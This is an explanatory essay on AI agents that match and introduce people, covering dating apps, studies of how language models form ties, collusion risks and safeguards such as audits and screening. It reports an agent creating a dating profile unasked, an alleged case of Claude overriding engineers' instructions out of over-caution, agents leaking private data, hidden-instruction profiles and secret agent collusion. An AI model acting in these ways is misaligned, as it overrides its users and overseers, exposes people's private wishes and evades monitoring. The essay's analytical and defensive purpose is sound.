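Known, a dating app, launched in San Francisco in February 2026. According to SFist (2026), the app replaces profiles, swiping and in-app messages with a spoken interview and offers one match at a time. Users pay $15 to secure a date, which also discourages no-shows, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026).

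Known's founders say that half of its matches agree to a date. If this means that both people agree in half of all pairs, each person must say yes about 71% of the time, assuming the two decide independently. If it means that half of the individuals say yes, only about a quarter of pairs will agree to meet, under the same assumption. The figure doesn't show whether the dates go well.

Marie Lansley, a user of Known, described a disappointing match in South China Morning Post's *No more swiping* (2026). She had talked to Known's AI voice for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later, Known offered her a match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He wasn't her type, and she was reluctant to pay $15 to meet him.

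Joey, another AI matchmaker, also starts with a call. It then verifies users, shares photos, introduces people by text and advises them as the dates proceed. George Washington University's *AI is Becoming the New Matchmaker* (2026) lists Tinder, Bumble, Facebook Dating and Grindr among the older companies adding AI matchmaking, coaching or assistants. Justin McLeod, then chief executive of the dating app Hinge, told Fortune (2025) that AI could act like a personal matchmaker or coach but would never automate dating altogether.

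### What changes when software can ask

An interview is more useful when people's wishes are harder to write down. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, makes this point about the matching methods of Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics. These methods assign new doctors to hospitals and pupils to schools, and they work because each side can rank its options. A young doctor can rank a dozen hospitals after visiting them, but nobody can rank 286,000 strangers, and a form with drop-down menus captures little of why one stranger would suit better than another. An agent that asks follow-up questions can learn more and do the ranking itself. But Lansley's experience shows that people may not be able to describe what attracts them, even in conversation.

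Knowing someone's purpose also changes which errors matter. If Facebook suggests the wrong Carl to Ben, Ben ignores him. But if Ben has told an agent that he wants to leave his job, and its search reveals this to someone at his company, he may lose the job before he has found another.

An agent that works across platforms also makes the effects harder to measure. Su and colleagues could study Who to Follow because Twitter recorded every follow, and follows on Bluesky are public. But if an agent introduces two people in a WhatsApp chat and they go on to meet for lunch, their tie may never be recorded anywhere. The company running the agent would know about the introduction but might not know that they became friends.

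Users give up some control when the agent takes the first steps. In early 2026, Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an agent with OpenClaw, a tool that lets AI models carry out tasks such as sending email. He told it to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. Luo told the news agency AFP that he was looking for love, but that the profile didn't show who he really was (*Hot bots*, The Star, 2026).

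Luo had not asked for a dating profile, though "other platforms" could be read to include dating sites. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be hard to know whether an agent misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to. The case also shows how agents can weaken double consent. If both people's agents can accept a match, two people may be introduced when neither has agreed.

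AFP also found that one of the site's most popular profiles, "June Wu", used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Andy Chun of Hong Kong Polytechnic University thought a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. A dating service can also create false profiles itself. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), Anthropic uncovered a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. Three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls.

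### How language models choose connections

An agent searching a large registry has to pick a few people, and its picks depend on its language model. In *Network formation and dynamics among multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2025) asked models to build social networks one tie at a time. In one experiment, they gave each of 50 simulated people a random location, hobby and favourite colour. A model played each person in turn and chose up to five friends from descriptions of the others.

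Every model tended to choose people who resembled the person it was playing. A shared favourite colour, though a poor reason to become friends, counted about as much as a shared hobby. A shared lucky number had a much smaller effect. In other experiments the models favoured people who already had many connections, and the newer models did so more strongly than GPT-3.5, the oldest.

The models also favoured people with shared contacts. To test this, Papachristou and Yuan divided 50 people into two equal clusters, with a 0.5 probability of a tie between two people in the same cluster and 0.1 between two in different clusters. Well over half of the ties that the models added ran within a cluster, which Papachristou and Yuan interpret as reinforcing the division. But about 83% of the ties in such a network already run within clusters, so the added ties would make it more segregated only if more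 than 83% of them did too. If ties were added at random, only about 35% would run within clusters, so the models mixed the groups much less than random ties would have.

An earlier version of the paper, *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs* (2024), gives details of a test on real data, including Facebook friendships at three American universities. The researchers removed one friend from a student's list, hid that friend among 15 candidates, and asked a model to choose one. They then fitted a formula in which the chance that the model, playing student *i*, chooses candidate *j* is proportional to

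*d*ⱼᵃ × *w*ᵢⱼᵇ × *c*ᵢⱼᵍ

where *d*ⱼ is the candidate's number of friends, *w*ᵢⱼ the number of traits the two share, and *c*ᵢⱼ the number of friends they share. The exponents *a*, *b* and *g* show how much each one counts.

| Model, with data from Caltech | Popularity (*a*) | Similarity (*b*) | Shared friends (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.41 | 1.95 | 0.59 |
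| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 | 0.28 | 2.43 | 0.84 |

Doubling a candidate's similarity to the student makes GPT-4 almost four times as likely to choose them, while doubling the number of shared friends makes it only 1.5 times as likely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave similarity and shared friends about equal weight. So two agents searching the same registry on behalf of the same person could return quite different people. The models' preferences also depended on the setting. In data on calls and texts within a company, they preferred people of a different rank, which the researchers compare with employees seeking out managers to advance their careers.

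When Papachristou and Yuan surveyed people about similar choices, their answers closely matched the models'. This similarity is useful for simulating human networks, but people may not want it in an assistant. In the earlier version of their paper, they argue that humans form tight groups partly because they can keep up with only so many people, and that models, which have no such limit, needn't do the same.

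These results may not carry over to introducing agents. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and far more capable ones have replaced them. They were also choosing friends for an invented person, with little information beyond traits and ties. An agent looking for childcare for Dina has a more relevant criterion than her favourite colour. The danger is greatest when a user asks for something vague, like "interesting people", and the model has to supply the criterion.

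The researchers also tried a version of double consent, in which the model playing the chosen person had to confirm each tie, and it always did. If agents approve introductions on their users' behalf as readily as these models did, a second consent adds no protection. But the models had no instructions to be selective, and an agent given its user's preferences might refuse more often.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied ties between the agents themselves. They ran networks of 100 agents that exchanged evidence to answer questions or debated the questions. In each interaction, one agent wrote a message to persuade another to connect, and the recipient decided how strong the connection should be. Types of agent that were already prominent gained more connections. Among agents of the same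 model family, the stronger models became central. But when the researchers instructed agents to play different roles, weaker models sometimes became central, and false information then spread further.

Part of this effect comes from the set-up, because the program that ran the experiment showed prominent types to others more often, much as a link recommender displays popular accounts more. Strengthening the effect of prominence on connections improved the group's answers when the capable agents were central, and weakening it improved them when they weren't. If introducing agents formed networks like these, a person's chance of an introduction could depend on which agent represented them, as well as on what they had to offer.

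Other researchers have asked models to name experts. *Who Gets Named* (2026) describes four audits, all about scholars. One measured whether GPT-4, Claude and Llama-3 named real Nobel laureates and leading figures, how often they refused, and whether they named men and women equally. Another checked six models' answers against publication records, and a third extended the test to 22 models, including some that could search the web. The largest compared 43 models across six disciplines while varying the language and location of the person asking. *Who Gets Recommended* (2025) asked models for 50 real scholars in a field, each with one of their most famous essays, to look for disparities by gender, race and country.

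These audits mostly test what models have learned about people with a public record. The last one also favours well-known scholars because it asks for famous essays. An introducing agent more often has to choose between people it knows only from interviews. Li's master's thesis comes closer to that task. Li had language-model agents judge dating profiles, ranked the profiles with a version of the Elo system used in chess, and found demographic biases in the ratings.

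A model can also influence matches by writing the software that makes them. Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the matchmaking company Keeper, said in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had gone against his engineers' instructions and changed the company's code so that it ignored members' preferences about skin tone. He cited an audit the company had run with another AI model. Faisal (2026), in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*, reports that in one test, a member who marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important" lost the preference for eye colour as well. By Keeper's count, the software had discarded the preferences of about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks. Anthropic attributed the changes to over-caution and denied sabotage.

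Some people would welcome the change, since Hwang and colleagues found that platforms with race filters tended to produce more same-race marriages. But if Kozloski's account is right, the rule for who met whom changed without the company or its members deciding to change it.

It is unclear whether anyone has run a trial of how introducing agents affect a real network. In an earlier version of their paper, Papachristou and Yuan left tests on real platforms to future research. A company like Boardy could run such a trial by delaying introductions for a random half of its willing pairs and counting, a year later, how many in each half had met and how many worked together. Until then, the experiments with simulated people are useful for learning how the models tend to behave, but they are a poor guide to the networks that would result.

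### Would they help harmful coalitions most?

Forethought warns that confidential coordination tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. The worry about introductions is that people who want to harm others have trouble finding partners, and that introducing agents will make finding them easier. Harmful coalitions will become more common if agents help these people at least as much as they help everyone else and existing checks don't keep up, though each step in this argument is open to dispute.

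Some harmful people have trouble finding partners, because few others share their aims and asking around could get them arrested. Price-fixers, by contrast, usually know who their competitors are. For example, an agent that helped one of a town's two gravel suppliers find the other would save its user almost nothing.

Trust may be a larger obstacle than search, even for people who don't know where to look. Suppose a smuggler would gain $10,000 by working with a stranger but lose $200,000 if the stranger turned out to be an informer. The partnership is worth the risk only if the chance that the stranger is an informer is below about 5%. An agent that finds 20 strangers doesn't make any of them more trustworthy. If 1 in 20 strangers were informers, a smuggler who approached all 20 would have a 64% chance of meeting at least one.

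Agents might also make it easier for strangers to trust each other. A profile drawn from ten years of someone's email is harder to fake than a story told in a bar, and an agent could vouch for the profile without revealing it. But police could use software to pose as thousands of would-be accomplices at once, where an officer can manage only a few, and criminals who knew this would be less likely to trust strangers they found through a registry. The VK study doesn't settle whether finding partners or trusting them matters more, because hate crimes by lone attackers, who needed no partner, seem to have risen too.

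It's also uncertain how much easier agents would make the search, since Facebook groups, forums and search engines already help people with rare aims find each other. Agents are most useful to people who have no group name to search for or are afraid to join a visible group.

#### Who gains most from a cheaper search

Harmful coalitions may gain more than others from AI introductions, partly because their members have to search for each other in secret. A patient with a rare disease can look for other patients by asking a doctor or posting online, but a would-be attacker who looks for accomplices openly risks being caught. A private search is therefore more useful to the attacker.

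In a footnote, Forethought gives a reason to expect the opposite. Small cliques with clear interests often find it easier to recognise and act on what they share, and in extreme cases they become cartels or oligarchies. If so, easier introductions would do more for the large, scattered groups that have not organised. Forethought adds that this is why tyrants have tried to limit networking.

The economist Mancur Olson made a related argument in the 1960s. In a small group, each member gets a large share of whatever the group achieves, so each has a reason to contribute. The gravel ring earns its two members $300 each. It costs the town $900, or 90 cents per person if 1,000 residents share the loss equally, which is not worth an evening at a meeting. If agents could find the residents who object, draft a complaint and ask a supplier in the next town for a price, organising might cost each resident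 less than 90 cents. The suppliers would gain much less from agents because they can already contact each other easily.

This objection doesn't cover every case. Olson's main point was that members of a large group are tempted to leave the work to others, and they are still tempted after they have found one another. The objection also applies to harmful groups whose members already know one another, but would-be attackers in different cities do not.

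| Group | Do the members know of one another? | What an introducing agent would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Two gravel suppliers in one town | Yes | Very little |
| Residents who overpay for gravel | Partly | Organising gets cheaper, but each can still leave it to others |
| Scattered patients with a rare disease | No | A great deal |
| Scattered would-be attackers | No | A great deal, if they can trust one another |

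The argument is therefore weakest for cartels and strongest for small numbers of people with a rare, violent aim. A few successful introductions between such people could outweigh many useful ones, so a favourable average would not be very reassuring.

#### Whether checks would keep up

A friend who introduces two people usually knows something about both, and will hear about it if one cheats the other. Forethought fears that automated introductions could lead to more selfishness and crime because they do less to encourage people to treat others well. Platforms may also become less able to police introductions. Facebook can stop suggesting a group because the group is on Facebook. But if an agent finds two people on LinkedIn, messages them on WhatsApp and books a call by email, each company has a record of only part of what happened.

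The operator of an introducing agent may hold a full record of how people came to meet. To match people by their wishes, the agent needs a statement of what each person wants, and a registry can store that statement with its date and a list of who searched for it. A conversation in a bar leaves no such record. Facebook's task force could work out how the Stop the Steal groups had grown only because the company had logged the invitations. People who know about the record may keep their harmful aims out of the registry, but then the agent can't match them by those aims.

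People may disguise their requests. A supplier who wants to fix prices could ask to meet "others in the trade who value stable prices", and an honest trade association might use the same words. The record would also be less complete if the operator couldn't read the entries, or if many small operators each held part of the registry. Forethought considers both centralised and decentralised versions possible and doesn't say which is better.

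Records also help only if someone reads them. At five minutes each, checking Boardy's 336,768 introductions would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. A language model could do a first pass far faster, so checks can speed up along with introductions if the operator is willing to check. Meta's staff were discussing the fact that the company was suggesting minors to adults years before a court ordered it to stop.

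### Building carefully or not at all

Forethought concludes that building coordination tools carefully is better than not building them. It expects very large benefits, such as higher productivity and fewer wars. It also thinks better coordination is close to necessary for developing advanced AI safely, because developers that can't make agreements with each other will feel pressure to race. The same tools could help people organise against cartels and plotters.

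Forethought also thinks that someone will build these tools whatever it does. By starting early, careful developers could influence which versions exist and how seriously people take the risks. Boardy and Known are evidence that companies will build introducing agents without waiting for a solution to the risks. A careful project is less certain to change what others build. It might set a standard that customers and regulators come to expect, or it might just show competitors that there is a market.

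Forethought's third reason is that some uses seem safe. Its examples are transparent group facilitation and widely available software for analysing an organisation's rules, so this reason does not support background networking. Forethought says it is not sure how agents that make introductions could keep people's wishes private without also hiding collusion. It calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and asks for more analysis.

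A commenter on Forethought's newsletter thought it had underrated the risk, because the same components that enable cooperation also "enable highly efficient collusion". The commenter also asked who would control the tools, and expected power to concentrate wherever agreements are made. A company that ran the main registry could favour some users in its searches, and the people it passed over would have no way of knowing.

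Other critics worry more about the agents than about their users. If most introducing agents ran on the same language model, any blind spot or favouritism in that model would affect introductions everywhere at once. A change of this kind at Keeper affected only that company's members. People could also manipulate the agents, for example by hiding an instruction in their profile that tells any agent reading it to recommend them.

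Honest agents might put their users at a disadvantage. If Dina's agent truthfully states that she is free only on Sundays, while Tariq writes his own entry and falsely promises three evenings a week, his entry will attract more offers. Dina could then switch to an agent that exaggerates for her. If enough people did the same, the registry would fill with unreliable wishes and offers.

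## Safeguards for AI agents that make introductions

An introducing agent works only if people tell it what they want, and some of them want things they would hide from an employer, a relative or the police. Forethought warns that if many people can read these requests, companies and governments can use them for surveillance, harassment or exploitation, but if nobody can read them, criminals can collude in private. For example, a registry rule that hides a parent's request for childcare from strangers may well also hide a builder's request for rivals who will take turns winning council contracts.

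Forethought suggests that limiting who can see which details might reduce both dangers. It also sketches AI auditors for confidential data, which could offer another partial answer by independently auditing a registry that stays closed to everyone else.

### Filters on who sees what

A filter can hide names from an agent searching the registry, but a description can still identify someone. Suppose 20,000 parents live in the north of Dina's city, 1 in 20 works nights, and 1 in 10 of those is free only on Sundays. That description fits 100 people. Two more details, each cutting the group to a tenth, would leave only Dina, and a colleague who ran the search could recognise her.

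People can also search under false pretences. A secret policeman could say he wants to join a protest, wait for matches and accept them all. Requiring both sides to consent wouldn't stop him, because the protesters would accept too. Users also have to trust whoever sets the filter's rules, and any government that can force the operator to change them.

Agents can also leak private information. Privacy researchers use the term "contextual integrity" for the principle that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 AI agents on 936 everyday tasks that needed no private information. In one example, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sent the hiring manager details of a background check.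 The best agent leaked private information in 32.5% of tasks and the worst in 94.4%. On average, the agents leaked credit card information 17.1% of the time but personal preferences, which introducing agents handle, 84.7% of the time. Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to make leaks more likely, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, so everyday rates may be lower.

One agent's leak can also lead others to reveal private information. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, gave 2,533 simulated agents private profiles of invented people and let them post on an imitation of Moltbook for 25 simulated days. Agents were at least five times as likely to reveal something sensitive after seeing another agent do so. Explicit privacy instructions reduced leaks, but the leakage rate stayed above 37.8%.

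*Capable but Careless* (2026) found that 12 of 15 agents that operate a computer for their users leaked information in more than half of the test scenarios, and several of the most useful agents were among the leakiest. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found that better system design reduced leaks by agents that serve several people at once, but the models still misjudged who was allowed to see what. A registry is therefore safer if its code withholds a detail from the searching agent than if the agent receives the detail with an instruction to keep it secret. Dina's own agent still has to know her wishes and could leak them.

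### Auditing a sealed registry

In Forethought's sketch, two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and give it a list of questions. It reads all of one organisation's data, answers the questions, and reports whether it had good access and whether anyone tried to distort its conclusions. It then deletes its copy. A competition authority might have such an auditor check a registry and report how many of last month's introductions connected companies that bid for the same contracts. The authority would learn the number without reading anyone's wishes.

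The authority has to trust that the operator handed over the whole registry and not a cleaned-up copy. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect a counterfeit environment. Users have to trust that the auditor keeps no data and sends none out. A more ambitious version might guarantee this through its hardware design. Both sides have to trust the auditor's judgement, but people could plant text in their entries to mislead it. Forethought considers such an auditor harder to build than most of its other proposals, because the most useful versions need very high reliability.

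A sealed registry can also leak private information through its answers. Suppose a government asks how many people in a village want to join a banned church, and then asks the same about everyone in the village except one man. If the answers are 5 and 4, the government knows that he wants to join. Somebody has to refuse such questions, and in a country that bans churches, that person would need protection from the government.

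### Asking what an introduction is for

Filters and audits control who can learn what the registry contains. An operator can also intervene in the introductions themselves. To find a good match, an agent already has to ask why its user wants an introduction, so it can refuse some purposes, such as fixing prices or finding someone to help commit an assault.

Users can lie about why they want an introduction, but a would-be attacker who asks for hiking partners will mostly meet hikers. A recorded lie may also help prosecutors. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes certificates in which companies bidding for a contract state that they have not consulted their competitors. Companies can still talk to each other, but the certificate makes them easier to prosecute because a false statement is itself an offence.

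When both people have agents, either agent can refuse an introduction. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which two AI agents could form a secret alliance only if both activated it. A single model that refused blocked most of the alliances that other models sought. By the same logic, if 9 in 10 agents refused harmful introductions, only 1 random pair in 100 would have two agents willing to make one. But conspirators don't choose their agents at random, and can both pick one that never refuses.

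A ban can also push people towards a rival service. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example in which two companies each choose an AI agent to bargain for them, and the second company can add a tool that looks up market prices. If the platform bans the tool, the companies' combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second company's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so it would do slightly better on a platform that allowed the tool.

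Madmon and Tennenholtz say that bans suit platforms that control the tools agents can use, but may encourage people to get round them elsewhere. A platform could instead charge for choices it wants to discourage. But open-source and decentralised systems often have no authority that can collect payments, so a decentralised registry would struggle to enforce a ban or a charge.

### Screening introductions

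Software can also flag suspicious requests. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 introductions serve a harmful coalition. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be right, even though the filter sounds accurate. The table shows how the result changes with the filter.

| Filter | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
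|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A better model: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| A higher threshold: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| The first filter, used only on 50,000 introductions that include 80 of the harmful ones | 72 | 499 | 13% |

The European Union has faced a similar problem with a proposed law, nicknamed "chat control", under which messaging services would scan for child sexual abuse. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* argues that scanning everyone produces many false alarms because so few people are guilty. Better models, higher thresholds and more staff to review alarms help. Scanning a smaller, riskier group also helps, but it misses harmful introductions outside that group, and somebody has to choose the group.

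At five minutes each, staff could read all 10,089 alarms from the first filter in about half a working year, but they could rarely tell in that time what two people intend to do together. If each alarm needed ten hours of investigation, the work would take about 58 working years. If reviewers wrongly upheld 5% of the false alarms, about 500 innocent introductions would remain under suspicion, compared with the 90 harmful ones.

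#### What real screening has produced

Automated screening works best when it looks for something specific. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection notes that critics predicted many false alarms from PhotoDNA, software that compares images with known abuse material, but that this did not happen. A registry, however, has no list of known conspiracies to check its introductions against. Detecting grooming is a closer comparison, because software has to infer an adult's intentions from a conversation. *Chat control decoded*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, cites a best case in which software classified 92% of cases correctly. If a filter correctly classified 92% of both harmful and harmless introductions, and 100 in every million were harmful, it would produce 92 true alarms and 79,992 false ones per million introductions.

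Large numbers of reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports of suspected abuse material from the American clearing house that collects them from platforms. Only 106,353 concerned anything criminal under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). Some of the rest presumably involved material that is illegal in the United States but not in Germany, so they were not all software errors. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that the volume had overwhelmed officers, and that the office passed on cases to state authorities about 16,000 times.

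Screening by people is also imprecise. Prevent, a UK programme that tries to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, takes referrals from teachers, doctors, relatives and others. They often know the person they refer, whereas a filter has only a few lines of text. In the year to September 2025 Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, according to Eastern Eye's *Children aged 11 to 15 lead extreme right-wing referrals, data shows*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that officials adopted 1,810 of them as cases and that 56% of those people agreed to receive support. So about 1 in 6 referrals became a case, and about 1 in 10 ended with the person agreeing to support.

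Officials may direct a person to other help even if they don't adopt the referral, so an unadopted referral isn't necessarily a false alarm. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) says that a referral creates no criminal record and that support is voluntary, but also that rising numbers have put pressure on the system. The Children's Commissioner for England found that 54% of the 8,778 referrals in an earlier year involved children, and that 71% of those children had no specific extremist ideology. An operator could copy Prevent's mild first response by delaying a flagged introduction or asking a question about it, and report to the police only with stronger evidence.

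#### What false alarms mean for lawful minorities

False alarms will fall more heavily on persecuted minorities, dissidents and patients with stigmatised diseases, because they ask for secrecy, as conspirators do. Suppose these groups account for 20,000 of the million introductions, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of theirs. They would receive 2,000 false alarms, a fifth of the total, despite accounting for only 2% of introductions. If each alarm is independent, a member of these groups would have an 88% chance of at least one false alarm over 20 introductions, compared with about 15% for everyone else.

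The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar conclusion about automated searches for terrorists. It warned that even well-run programmes would probably produce many false positives and invade the privacy of law-abiding people.

Determined users can also mislead the filter. The security expert Schneier (2008) argued in *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work* that terrorists would deliberately feed such systems false information, so the systems would catch only the careless ones. He also pointed to the lack of suitable training data. Language models understand text far better than the software of 2008 did, which weakens the objection about training data, but they don't help much if conspirators write nothing incriminating. The people who keep setting off alarms may be innocent users who see no need to watch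 their words.

### Mixing in candidates from other circles

An agent can include some people from outside a user's usual circles among its candidates. Studies of people support this safeguard relatively well. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, cites experiments in which researchers induced friendships between people of different ethnic groups. Diaries and physiological measurements showed that participants then felt less stress when dealing with the other group. The conversations that a German newspaper project arranged between political opponents also reduced hostility.

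Models also suggest benefits for whole networks. In *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks through Link Recommendations* (2025), suggesting some contacts across groups always raised average welfare, and suggesting only such contacts did better than mixing them with others. In another model, giving shared contacts a little weight kept opposing camps connected. But people may like more varied suggestions less. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models software that takes account of opinions in the user's social network when recommending posts. The further the software looked beyond the user's immediate contacts, the fewer clusters of opinion formed and the less satisfied users were. If the same holds for introductions, a rival that offers only like-minded matches could draw users away.

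Mixing can also change how much support people see around them. Someone who joins in only when at least 25% of a group takes part will join if 12 of 40 members (30%) are active. If 20 outsiders enter the group and don't take part, the share falls to 20% and the person stays out. This would weaken a union drive as much as a plan for a riot. The 12 active members could also start a second group without the outsiders.

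Mixing in candidates from other circles does little to stop two people who are determined to find each other. If 3 of a would-be attacker's 10 candidates come from other circles, he ignores them and contacts the other 7, which at most makes his search a little longer.

### Limits on the number of introductions

An operator could limit how many introductions a person receives each month and how many new members a group can gain through the agent. This would mainly restrict recruiters like the few people who sent a large share of the Stop the Steal invitations. With a limit of 20 introductions a month, someone who wanted to reach 500 people would need 25 months. The limit would not affect Dina, who needs one childminder.

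Facebook limited invitations, and its internal task force judged the limits only partly effective. This evidence comes from real use, but the task force had no similar period or group without the limits for comparison. Limits on introductions also differ from limits on invitations, because an agent's user usually wants a few good matches, not a crowd.

Recruiters can get around a limit on each account by opening more accounts. A recruiter who can reach 20 people a month with one account could reach 500 with 25. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy or slightly modify an AI agent at almost no cost, which makes it hard to tie a penalty to one agent. An operator could verify people's identities and allow each person only one account, but it would then hold everyone's legal name alongside their private wishes, so a leak or a government order would do more damage.

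Limits on how fast groups grow can also slow useful groups. If a group for patients with a rare disease could gain only 10 members a month, it would take two and a half years to reach 300. A harmful coalition of two people needs only one introduction, so no reasonable limit would stop it. Idowu and colleagues suggest that software monitoring the agents impose rate limits only when it detects a suspicious pattern.

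### Stricter rules for minors

A rule based on age, such as the New Mexico court's order against recommending minors' accounts to unconnected adults, doesn't depend on guessing anyone's intentions. An equivalent rule for introducing agents could keep adults' agents from searching wishes entered by minors. If a 15-year-old wanted a guitar teacher, the agent would introduce the teacher to a parent.

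This would protect most children with little downside, but some can't safely involve their parents. A gay teenager in a hostile home may need an adult to talk to, and a message to his parents could put him in danger. The agent could introduce him to a youth charity that vets its volunteers and let the charity choose the adult.

The rule fails if people lie about their age. Suppose 10,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users are children who claim to be adults. An age check that catches 90% of these children and mistakes 1% of adults for children would find 9,000 children and wrongly restrict 9,900 adults. Almost half of the users it flagged would be children, because children posing as adults are far more common here than harmful coalitions were in the last example. A wrongly restricted adult can also prove their age, whereas nobody can easily prove that they aren't planning a crime.

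Adults posing as children are rarer and more dangerous. If 100 of 100,000 self-declared minors were adults, the same check would find 90 of them and wrongly flag 999 real children. The operator could ask a parent or school to confirm the flagged accounts before introducing anyone to them, but some users would switch to a service that asks fewer questions. The New Mexico order appears to be on hold, so there is no evidence from it yet on how well such a rule works.

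### Logs, audits and rewards for informers

Idowu and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents that collude, such as pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. They list the measures that governments and companies use against human cartels, including fines, leniency, audits and changes to market rules, and look for equivalents for AI. Their mapping is conceptual and includes no new experiments. With introducing agents, the colluding parties are mostly people, so some of the original measures apply directly, since a price-fixer who opens a new account still risks prison.

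Idowu and colleagues recommend designing systems to log the messages that agents exchange, the actions they take and the changes they make to their memory. Auditors could then examine suspicious cases and a random sample of the others. If 100 in a million introductions were harmful, a random audit of 1% would find, on average, only one of them. Random audits work better against repeat offenders. If a ring arranged 50 meetings through the agent, a 1% audit would have a 39% chance of finding at least one.

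Auditors may still misread the evidence they collect. Agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and two agents may act alike only because they run on similar models. Idowu and colleagues call the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation the "boundary problem". They suggest closer scrutiny for weak signs, tighter restrictions after an audit, and penalties only for strong evidence.

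#### Turning members against each other

Leniency gives a cartel's members a reason to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, one of the members, would have been fined about €1.2 billion but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Some American agencies go further and pay informers a share of the fines.

Suppose the two gravel suppliers, who each gain $300 a year from their agreement, face fines of $2,000 each, and the authorities catch 1 ring in 10 every year. Staying silent is worth $300 minus an expected fine of $200, or $100 a year. Immunity alone wouldn't persuade either supplier to confess, because confessing would leave them with $0 instead of $100. A $500 reward for the first to confess would persuade them, and each would know that the other was tempted too. The reward must be smaller than the partner's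 fine, or the two could form a cartel, have one report the other, and share the profit.

Rewards also affect people who have not yet met. The smuggler's partnership with a stranger stopped being worthwhile once more than about 5% of strangers were informers. If a reward raised that share from 3% to 6%, he would avoid the partnership without the police doing anything.

Most of the evidence for leniency and rewards comes from real cases. Idowu and colleagues cite research suggesting that American reward schemes greatly increase the number of good tips. They also describe a simulation in which pricing programs learned to collude and largely stopped when the researchers penalised prices above the market average. Penalties may work differently on people who use agents, since people can weigh the chance of getting caught before they start.

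Rewards for reporting people could do serious harm under bad laws. A government that bans a religion could pay people to register as believers and report whoever answers. Even under good laws, people may falsely report rivals or unpopular groups, and checking their claims takes time. Rewards probably also work less well on people who share a violent belief, because they may care less about money than price-fixers do.

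A service that keeps no logs would attract people who want secrecy, most of them for lawful reasons. If all 100 harmful introductions moved to such a service along with 10,000 lawful ones, about 1% of the introductions there would be harmful, compared with 0.01% on the larger service they left. Police would have fewer introductions to search but no records to help them, and the lawful users would look more suspicious than before.

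### Measuring concentration

None of these safeguards directly shows whether an agent is gathering a group together. One simple measure is concentration, the number of introductions within a group divided by the number expected if the agent drew pairs at random. The expected number is

*M* × *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

where *M* is the total number of introductions, *n* the number of people in the group and *N* the number of users. A value of 1 means that group members meet each other as often as chance would predict, and a higher value means that they meet more often.

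Suppose an agent makes 50,000 introductions among 10,000 people, 100 of whom belong to a nationalist group. Random pairing would produce about 5 introductions between members. If the agent makes 99, the concentration is 20, meaning it introduces members to each other 20 times as often as random pairing would.

An agent that works well also produces high values for many harmless groups. If 100 of the users have the same rare disease and the agent makes 396 introductions among them, their concentration is 80, four times that of the nationalists. People who live near each other or share a profession will also score well above 1, with or without software, because they have reasons to meet.

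The measure also depends on how active people are. Suppose the 100 nationalists take up 4% of all the places in introductions, though they are 1% of users. If the agent ignored their politics but kept each person's number of introductions the same, about 80 introductions would be between two nationalists (50,000 × 0.04²). The concentration is then 99/80, or about 1.2, so most of the original 20 came from the group's heavy use of the agent.

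Small groups cause the opposite problem. The expected number of introductions between two particular people is 0.001, so a single introduction gives them a concentration of 1,000. Every pair the agent has introduced would get the same score, so the score couldn't distinguish the gravel suppliers from Dina and Tariq.

A high value is therefore a reason to look more closely at what a group does. The measure is more informative when compared over time, such as before and after a change to the matching rule, provided the group's membership and activity stay about the same. But calculating it requires knowing who belongs to the group. A list of members is dangerous for a persecuted minority, so a sealed audit that reports only the final figure would be safer than letting the operator's staff compile the list.

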